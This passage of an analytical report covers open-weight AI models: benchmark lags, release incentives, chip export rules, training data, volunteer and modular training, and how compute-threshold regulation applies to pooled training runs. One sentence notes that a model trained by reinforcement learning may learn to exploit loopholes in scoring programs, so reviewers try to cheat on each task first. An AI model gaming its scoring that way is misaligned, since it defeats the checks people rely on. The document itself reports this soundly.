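Raschka's estimate of three months uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines many test results to put models from different years on a common scale. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The lag is the time since then.

K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from the United States, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Earlier releases had similar lags on the day their weights came out: 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for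 DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI combines a different set of tests and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

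The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how uneven the gap is. The last column gives the best score among the five closed models Amazon included.

| Test (scores in %) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming, public) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks, public) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
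| AI SWE (programming, private to Amazon) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private to Amazon) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's longest tasks it succeeds less than a fifth as often as the best closed model. Amazon designed the private tests and had an obvious reason to choose ones that suit Ergo. That could explain why Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on them, but not why both do much worse than the closed models.

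Models three months apart can therefore still differ greatly in what they can do. The three-month figure also covers only models that the public can use, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

### Why companies give weights away

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can also rent Ergo through Amazon's cloud, where a special mode on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 in the standard service.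 Because Amazon sells cloud computing, it can profit without charging for the weights if a free model persuades more companies to rent its machines.

Two products are complements when people use them together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists this effect among the reasons for supporting open models. Chip makers have the same incentive as cloud companies. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among 25 companies that signed an open letter asking Congress not to restrict open models prematurely.

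Moonshot has no cloud or chip business to promote, and for a young company attention may be worth more than exclusive control of its models. In *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, Chen describes the release of K2 as an attempt to regain attention and win wider adoption. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to its models, and K3 attracted so many customers in its first days that the company ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new subscribers. Openness can also help with recruitment, since researchers can show others what they have built. Lambert, who worked on the open OLMo models, says building them offered a distinctive career to someone who wasn't an AI insider.

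South Korea's government supports several developers through a "sovereign AI" project, which is meant to give the country strong models that don't depend on foreign suppliers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the resulting models, which has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active at a time. The model is larger than any that a volunteer or pooled project has trained.

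### Why they may stop

All these reasons depend on circumstances that can change. Meta is the clearest example. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay on Llama as one of the best explanations of why a company would release its models. Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company didn't make its money by selling access to AI. A year later, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release. In 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, but businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement once they exceed $20 million in revenue. Meta is probably the "major US lab" that, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), had just returned to open weights.

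A company that releases its model's weights has to compete with others selling access to the same model. Soon after Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers that hadn't paid to train the model were offering it through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to AI models. Most charged about the same as Moonshot. The $20 million threshold in K3's licence is an attempt to recover some of the training cost. Z.ai has also tightened its terms. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a standard permissive licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3, released in August, requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to go through a security review. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these conditions.

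Google restricted how people could use its earlier Gemma models, but it released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence.

Companies also have a safety reason to be cautious, because they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing it. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If stronger models need larger cuts of this kind, a company may prefer to keep them closed.

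### Chips abroad and other companies' outputs

The strongest open-weight models also depend on chip supplies their developers don't control. American export rules prevent Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. In 2025, Moonshot said it used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Tom's Hardware takes Moonshot's disclosures about K3 to suggest that the company used export-grade Nvidia chips and some from a second, unnamed supplier.

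Chinese developers could also rent better chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more. By Raschka's method, the lag of the best open model would then grow for months longer before each new release, unless another developer released a better open model in the meantime.

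Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers' progress depends on American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same behaviour from scratch. The technique is common, and Moonshot used it to train K3 from nine specialised "teacher" models of its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors, and in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing so on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

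Imitation alone would hardly explain how K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE, although it could have made the early training less expensive. If the American official is right, open models can follow the frontier closely only while other companies keep paying to advance it and keep selling access to the results. A volunteer project that trained on a stronger model's outputs would depend on those companies in the same way. It would also have to train in public, so the stronger model's owner could easily find out.

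### Fully open models

Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with enough information about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Nvidia comes closer than most companies, publishing much of the data for its Nemotron models. Most developers that release everything are public or non-profit bodies.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models. Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the most recent of these in Lambert's October 2026 list of important research models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025. Marin began at Stanford University as an "open lab", which conducts its research in public as it happens. The table gives the largest model each project released in 2025,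 with FLOP calculated by the rule of six.

| | Apertus | Olmo 3 | Marin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | about 6 trillion | about 6.4 trillion |
| FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | Swiss public supercomputer | the institute's cluster | lent by Google |

Apertus took about 13 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and Olmo 3 and Marin took more than twice as much. Public and non-profit institutes have therefore put more computing into a single model than any pooled run, and they have also published the data. Apertus still used only about 1/80 of Grok 4's total. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, Apertus's main run would have cost about $6 million.

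Amazon's comparison omits all three projects but includes Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developer has far more money than any of these institutes. Nemotron solved none of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.7% of those on DeepSWE, where K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%. It came much closer on GDPval, a test of ordinary professional work, scoring 78.7 points to K3.1 Pro's 89.0. The institutes' models from 2025 would presumably do no better than Nemotron on long programming tasks. Their developers mainly want to give researchers models whose training they can study from beginning to end, and a smaller model can serve that purpose well.

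Outsiders mostly take part in these projects after the models are trained, by using the published data and code in their own work. Staff and students trained Apertus, and the Allen Institute's employees and academic partners trained Olmo 3. Marin involves outsiders earlier. Its researchers describe each experiment publicly before running it, so anyone can criticise the plan or propose another one, and outsiders can compete to find more efficient ways of training small models. The public review resembles the way Linux developers review patches, and it makes good use of volunteers because judging an experiment takes knowledge that its organisers may lack. The organisers still decide which proposals get time on the large group of chips.

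### What each kind of funding can sustain

So far, only company money has produced open models close to the frontier. This can continue as long as a free model helps sell something else, such as cloud computing, chips or a subscription to the same model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability. But a company can end this arrangement for its own reasons, and the people who use its models have no say.

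Public and philanthropic funding is steadier than corporate funding, and it can pay for complete openness, which companies have little reason to provide. But the sums are small. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute's open models, less than a third of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Chips get cheaper, but the largest training runs grow so much faster that the ratio of the computing power they use to what a fixed annual budget can buy more than triples each year. Such funding can maintain a series of useful research models, but to keep pace with the frontier, a government would have to treat the model as major national infrastructure and increase the budget every year.

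Volunteers and small groups can build on the models that companies and public institutes release, as Prime Intellect did when it trained INTELLECT-3 from Z.ai's base model. Companies can't take back weights they have already published, so this work could continue for a while even if every company stopped releasing new ones, but it would soon rely on old models. If nobody released a stronger open model than K3.1 Pro, the best open model would be a full year behind by September 2027, by Raschka's measure.

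## Data, post-training and experiments: the work besides the main training run

A project with enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run would still need text for pretraining, tasks and example answers for post-training, and a design it had reason to believe would work at that size. Companies spend most of their research computing on working out what these should be.

### What the final run leaves out

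OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and roughly a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with two Chinese companies that had just listed their shares in Hong Kong:

| | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
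|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (text generated by other models) and models the companies never released. A "final run" here includes the released model's post-training.

The Chinese companies reported their total spending on research computing but not the cost of each model, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They converted each model's training FLOP, mostly taken from Epoch AI's database, into chip-hours at the speed chips achieve in practice, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each period's spending with the models released about three months later, because companies pay for training before a release.

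The shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, and it may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's spending covers only computing bought from other firms, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The shares are also based on dollars rather than FLOP, and chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments because they often sit idle between one experiment and the next.

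At these ratios, a company spends between 4.4 and 10.4 times as much on research computing as on its final runs. Applying those multiples to the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 gives a total of $2.2 billion to $5.1 billion. A volunteer project could probably manage with less, because it might aim for one good model instead of several products. BLOOM's final run caused 37% of the emissions from BigScience's computing, so the total was less than three times that of the final run, though BigScience was building a model close to GPT-3 two years after GPT-3.

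Small experiments are also much easier to divide among volunteers than a final run. Training a 1-billion-parameter test model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take one of the better gaming cards in Pluralis-8B about a week. A thousand owners could each test a different setting in that week, and their machines wouldn't need to communicate. But developers have to check whether an idea that works at a billion parameters still works at a hundred billion, and those tests need the same scarce clusters as the final run.

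### Learning from other people's experiments

Companies behind the frontier may be able to skip much of this work. They can read papers, hear what worked elsewhere, study a finished model's behaviour or train on its outputs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. If this saves a lot of computing, these companies would be expected to put a larger share of their budget into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

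Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is more sceptical, since even MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Large companies can also copy small ones, especially those that publish their models, and researchers move both ways between them. This is a stronger objection to keeping up with the frontier than to reaching a fixed level. An open project can't gain a lasting lead from experiments that its competitors can read, but it can still reach Grok 4's level more cheaply than xAI did.

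How much a follower can save depends on what the leaders publish. A follower could copy Kimi K3's published design, for instance, but would still have to work out what data to train it on.

### How much text is open

Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages for anyone to use, has collected more than 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts this at probably over 100 trillion tokens, while typical training sets have between 200 billion and 20 trillion. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of what a frontier run needs. For a model with *N* parameters:

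FLOP = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens of text. Grok 4 would have needed less text, because much of its computing went into reinforcement learning. But developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which increases the amount of text needed.

Raw web pages contain a lot of repetition and junk, so cleaned collections are much smaller. The largest discussed here is Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. It has about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Willison quotes Ai2 as saying that it doesn't collect from sites that explicitly disallow collection. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* offers the collection under an open licence, but such a licence covers only the collection, and the people who wrote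 the individual pages keep their copyright.

Anyone who publishes training data risks copyright complaints, which forced the Pile, EleutherAI's first collection, offline. EleutherAI and about a dozen other organisations then built a replacement from text whose owners had given permission or whose copyright had expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes this collection, which contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and code.

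They rejected licences that prohibit commercial use or changes, and sources where the person who uploaded a text may not have owned it. They also excluded text written by AI models, because it isn't settled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on copyrighted work. They used software to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons licence, but on many pages the licence applied only to a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech. A larger group of volunteers could extend this work, since checking each site or channel is a separate job that calls for some judgement.

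Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile. It beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half the tests and was particularly good at code. It did worse on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. For a second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either version on most tests. Open licences therefore seem to limit the amount of text more than its quality.

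Newer collections help somewhat. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, though Kandpal and colleagues note that it doesn't record the licence of every document. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text and describes openly licensed text as critically scarce outside English. Even Common Corpus holds about a twentieth of the 41 trillion tokens in the calculation above.

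### Sites that refuse

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an audit of three large training collections, which found almost no such restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, the restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the collections and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

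Most sites still allow crawling. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, more than 70% of those opt-outs were default settings chosen by a web-shop platform or other provider, not by the site's owner. Restrictions are more common among the sites with the most text. The audit found them on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

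Crawler blocking hurts volunteers more than companies. A publisher who blocks crawlers to keep out a company often blocks archives and researchers as well, because the file gives publishers no way to set rules based on what a crawler's owner intends to do with the text. In Lawenda's study, 18% to 53% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name also blocked Common Crawl, depending on the country. A company can pay the publisher for a licence, but an open project usually can't afford one, and a publisher that sells its archive is unlikely to let the buyer give it away.

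### What companies can collect or make

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists ways developers obtain data. Volunteers can use several, including downloading public collections, crawling the web and writing new examples. But they can't draw on conversations from a popular product, as OpenAI can. It has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI, and their conversations can show the company what people ask for and where its models fail. Volunteers also can't pay specialists for months of work. A doctor or lawyer might write a few examples for free, but post-training needs a steady supply of examples in whatever subject the model is worst at.

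Synthetic data is more promising, since it replaces some of the missing text with computing. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix for which a data company, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion. Most of the synthetic text consisted of rephrased web pages. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if a model with 8 billion parameters had written all of it:

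2 × 8 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a quarter of what it took to train Covenant-72B. Volunteers' machines could do this work separately, as they did for Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2, and a model of that size fits on a gaming graphics card. But rephrasing doesn't add facts that the original pages lack, and someone still has to test which kinds of synthetic text improve a model.

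### OpenAssistant: volunteers write the examples

The largest attempt to have volunteers do post-training work began in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. OpenAssistant, a project associated with the German non-profit LAION, asked people to write both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed 625,000 small tasks within a few months. They wrote about 153,000 messages in 35 languages and rated messages 461,000 times. The project added about 8,600 synthetic messages.

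The website split each conversation into steps, so that different people could write a question, answer it and rank the answers. Volunteers earned points, which depended partly on how others rated their work, and a "Trollboard" for moderators listed the users whose messages attracted the most complaints. Writing opening questions was so popular that the project needed a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got past the opening question and only 10,968 were complete.

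A small number of people wrote much of the text, as often happens in open-source software. The contributors who answered a survey had a median age of 26, and 89% of them were men. Spanish was the second most common language, largely because well-known Spanish-speaking researchers had promoted the project.

Kilcher and colleagues used the conversations to train existing open models, on computers lent by a company called Redmond AI. The results varied widely:

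| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | OpenAssistant Falcon 40B | OpenAssistant LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from comparisons of chat answers | 1110 | 1192 | 1068 |
| OpenAI's own set of tests | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Programming problems solved | 72% | 9% | 15% |

The Falcon column shows the version trained only on the volunteers' top-ranked conversations, and the LLaMA column shows the version also trained with reinforcement learning. Volunteers' examples could evidently teach a model to chat well, but the models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely differed from those of the models they started from. Reinforcement learning on the volunteers' rankings brought no consistent gain. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was because the volunteers ranked answers written by other people, whereas OpenAI had people rank its model's own answers.

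Yannic Kilcher, one of the founders, announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023. Willison (2023) summarises his reasons in *4th November 2023*: other teams were using the dataset, and running the servers and moderation had become more work than the team could justify. Some supporters were angry. JuliaBonita, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, blamed weak leadership and poor communication. Someone apparently on the team replied that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

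OpenAssistant found thousands of people willing to write, but not the few it needed to manage them. EleutherAI had lost its leaders a year earlier, also while interest in open models was high. The finished conversations in OpenAssistant's dataset remained useful after its organisers left, though, as finished software patches do.

### Practice tasks, tests and speed contests

Post-training has since moved towards reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, which suits volunteers better in some respects. A contributor can write a task, its tools and its scoring program on an ordinary computer. Prime Intellect's public library, which supplied tasks for INTELLECT-3, works this way. The quality of the tasks matters more than their number, because a model may learn to exploit any loophole in a scoring program. Reviewers therefore have to try to cheat on each task before anyone trains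 on it.

Volunteers can divide the work of testing finished models just as well. OpenAssistant measured its models with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free program that runs a large collection of tests the same way on any model. Anyone can add a test without changing the others. The drawback of working in public is that test questions and answers end up in training data, and open models already look better on public questions than on private ones.

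Speed contests, like the ones Marin runs, let outsiders improve the training method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan began in 2024, contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can on eight H100s. The starting version took 45 minutes. By early 2025 contestants had cut that to under three minutes, with each building on the published code of earlier record holders. A three-minute attempt costs 80 cents at $2 per chip-hour, so people can take part without a sponsor.

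Ideas from such a contest can reach very large models. During the speedrun, Jordan and others used eight chips to develop Muon, a better method for turning gradients into weight updates. Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but first had to modify it because some of the model's internal values grew out of control at larger sizes. Finding and fixing that problem required a company's cluster.

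### Models made from separately trained parts

Linux works partly because programmers can change one part and leave the rest alone. Raffel and Kandpal, in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, propose developing models the same way. Today a well-funded group usually decides how to build a model and never updates it after release. Their software, git-theta, records changes to a model's weights much as programmers record changes to code, so a community could improve the model in steps. For this to work at scale, people must be able to train parts separately and combine them without ruining the model.

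*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) copied a language model and trained each copy on one kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing. The copies did not communicate during training. Combining their predictions gave better results than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. The method worked poorly when the researchers divided the text at random, so a project can't give each volunteer an arbitrary portion of web text.

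*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the copies into a single mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each token. The combined model then needs further training as a whole, which again requires a central run on everyone's data.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids that step. Each contributor starts from the same public model, adds one new expert beside the public one, and trains only that expert and its matching row of the router on private text. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts also work fairly well with each other. The organiser then only has to put the router rows together, although a little extra router training on public text helps.

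Shi and colleagues compared the methods using four kinds of text:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with the final training on public text only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same text and twice the computing | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo did slightly better than joint training with the same amount of computing, though one might expect experts trained separately to do worse. The largest version had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time. It scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

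The method could also allow training on text that its owners won't publish. A newspaper could train an expert on its archive, contribute only the weights and have the expert removed later. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract mathematical documents from the combined model, they recovered 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend extra protection for private data.

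Post-training was harder to split. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing the shared layers made the experts much worse, probably because learning to behave differently involves more of the model than learning new facts. The paper's method, BAR, gradually unfreezes those layers and averages the different versions afterwards. Adding experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 31.3 to 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything together. The model became much better at the four skills, but its knowledge score didn't change and its reasoning score rose by only one point.

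In both projects a single research team trained all the parts, and FlexOlmo's private collections were stand-ins made from public data. The experiments were also small. Training the largest version of FlexOlmo took roughly as much computing as INTELLECT-1. FlexOlmo's public model alone needed 512 H100s for three days, and each expert then trained on a twentieth as much text. Extending a model therefore takes less computing when the parts are trained separately, but somebody still has to pretrain the base.

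Volunteers could start from a strong open-weight model instead, but each contributor has to run the shared model while training a new expert. This is manageable with a 7-billion-parameter model, but most people couldn't do it with one the size of Kimi K3.

### AI agents as research staff

Open projects have repeatedly run short of skilled people, and AI agents that write code and run experiments could do some of their work. An agent can clean a dataset, write a scoring program or monitor a training run overnight. Volunteers have access to capable open agents, but even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches the best closed models on some programming tests, does far worse than those models on very long tasks. Research often consists of such tasks, so companies probably gain more from their agents than volunteers do from open ones.

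Agents also make chips scarcer relative to ideas. Suppose an experiment takes an engineer two working days to prepare and then runs on eight H100s for a day, which costs $384. If an agent cuts the preparation to an hour, the same engineer can start 16 experiments in two days, and running them all costs about $6,100. A company with a large cluster can do that, but a volunteer project would have to choose one or two. The agents also need computing power, which the project must borrow or buy.

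Cheaper labour helps most with work that needs few chips, such as checking licences, writing tests or improving training code on a small model. People still have to decide which contributions to accept. Linux's maintainers already have more AI-written patches than they can comfortably review, and a model project that invited agents to submit datasets and scoring programs would need reviewers too.

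## Safety rules when no single party trains the model

Many AI safety rules and proposals depend on a government being able to order a company to test a model, delay it or stop training it. Such a company has an address, a bank account and large data centres. The rules apply to a known developer, to data centres above a certain size, or to training runs above a certain number of FLOP. A pooled training run may have hundreds of contributors in many countries, and none of them needs a large data centre.

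### Developers, buildings and thresholds

Ideas and data are easy to copy, so regulators have paid more attention to chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for training models on consumer machines, repeats the usual reasons why computing power is a good point of control. It is easy to detect and measure, suppliers can withhold it, and few firms make the chips. The number of FLOP used in training is also a rough guide to a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

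Spreading a run over several sites doesn't necessarily weaken these rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a company linking several data centres, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5, from a community supplying the machines with nobody in charge. People often confuse the two. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think governments can easily track the first kind. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier model, however many buildings they put it in, and laying optical fibre between the buildings in secret would be hard.

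Pooled training weakens rules about where chips are kept more than rules about training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit training. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each, so the contributors could have left their chips where they were, although the run as a whole would have needed approval under the agreement. Kryś and colleagues also warn that pooled training methods could help someone hide a large run from regulators.

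In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs. Lowering the limit would mean inspecting many more chip owners, most of them harmless. Barnett's plan would also restrict research on pooled training, presumably including methods such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo.

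Rules about developers have held up better, because every large pooled run so far has had an operator. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system had yet removed every central point of control, although several start-ups wanted to. FLOP thresholds apply to pooled runs too, as long as someone can count the operations. For a model near the systemic-risk threshold, the EU expects an estimate of training compute within 30% of the true figure. That could be difficult for an operator like Covenant AI, which could only estimate how much text its participants had processed.

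### Where the pooled models fall

The EU's AI Act is applied using two thresholds for training compute. Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that can generate language usually counts as a "general-purpose" model, and its provider must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Scher and colleagues propose lower thresholds with much stricter consequences.

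| Training FLOP | Source of the line | Consequence above it | Pooled models known to be above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience, Covenant-72B |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Duties for general-purpose models | Psyche Consilience, Covenant-72B |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | None |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | None |

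Training Covenant-72B took about half as much computing as the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and about a twentieth as much as the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same average speed, its participants would have reached the proposed ceiling in a little over six months and the EU threshold in more than five years.

Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some strong models of 2025 were only slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus, which came from universities and public institutes, also exceed the ceiling, so it would have prohibited them before it affected any pooled model.

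The EU's upper threshold has become outdated in the other direction. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it and another 22 that might be. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Raising the threshold to keep up with frontier models would put pooled projects even further below it.

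As training methods improve, models trained below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a project with only Covenant-72B's computing could match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today in nine months to just under three years. The leading companies would have improved too, so the project would still be behind them, but that offers little reassurance if the concern is whether its model has a particular dangerous ability.

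The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. That power may be needed for models like Kimi K3. Its pretraining may have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, yet K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier.

### Who answers for a jointly trained model

The EU AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover joint projects. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the provider of such a project's model is typically the coordinator, or in some cases the collaboration itself. Someone who only lends a computer therefore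 seems unlikely to be responsible for the model.

Covenant AI, Pluralis and Prime Intellect each designed a model, supplied the software and supervised the run, so they would be easy to identify as coordinators. BigScience would be harder to classify because it never became a legal entity, though its model, BLOOM, took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Hugging Face might count as the coordinator because its employees ran the training, but not merely because it hosts the weights. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that uploading a model to someone else's repository doesn't make the repository's owner the provider. For Teutonic, the Bittensor contest that replaced Covenant AI's training run, the provider could be the winning entrant, who may be anonymous, or the person who runs the contest.

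The law also applies only if someone makes the model available in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. Unpaid volunteers could argue that their work isn't commercial. A start-up that releases a model to promote its network would find that harder to argue. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject that interpretation.

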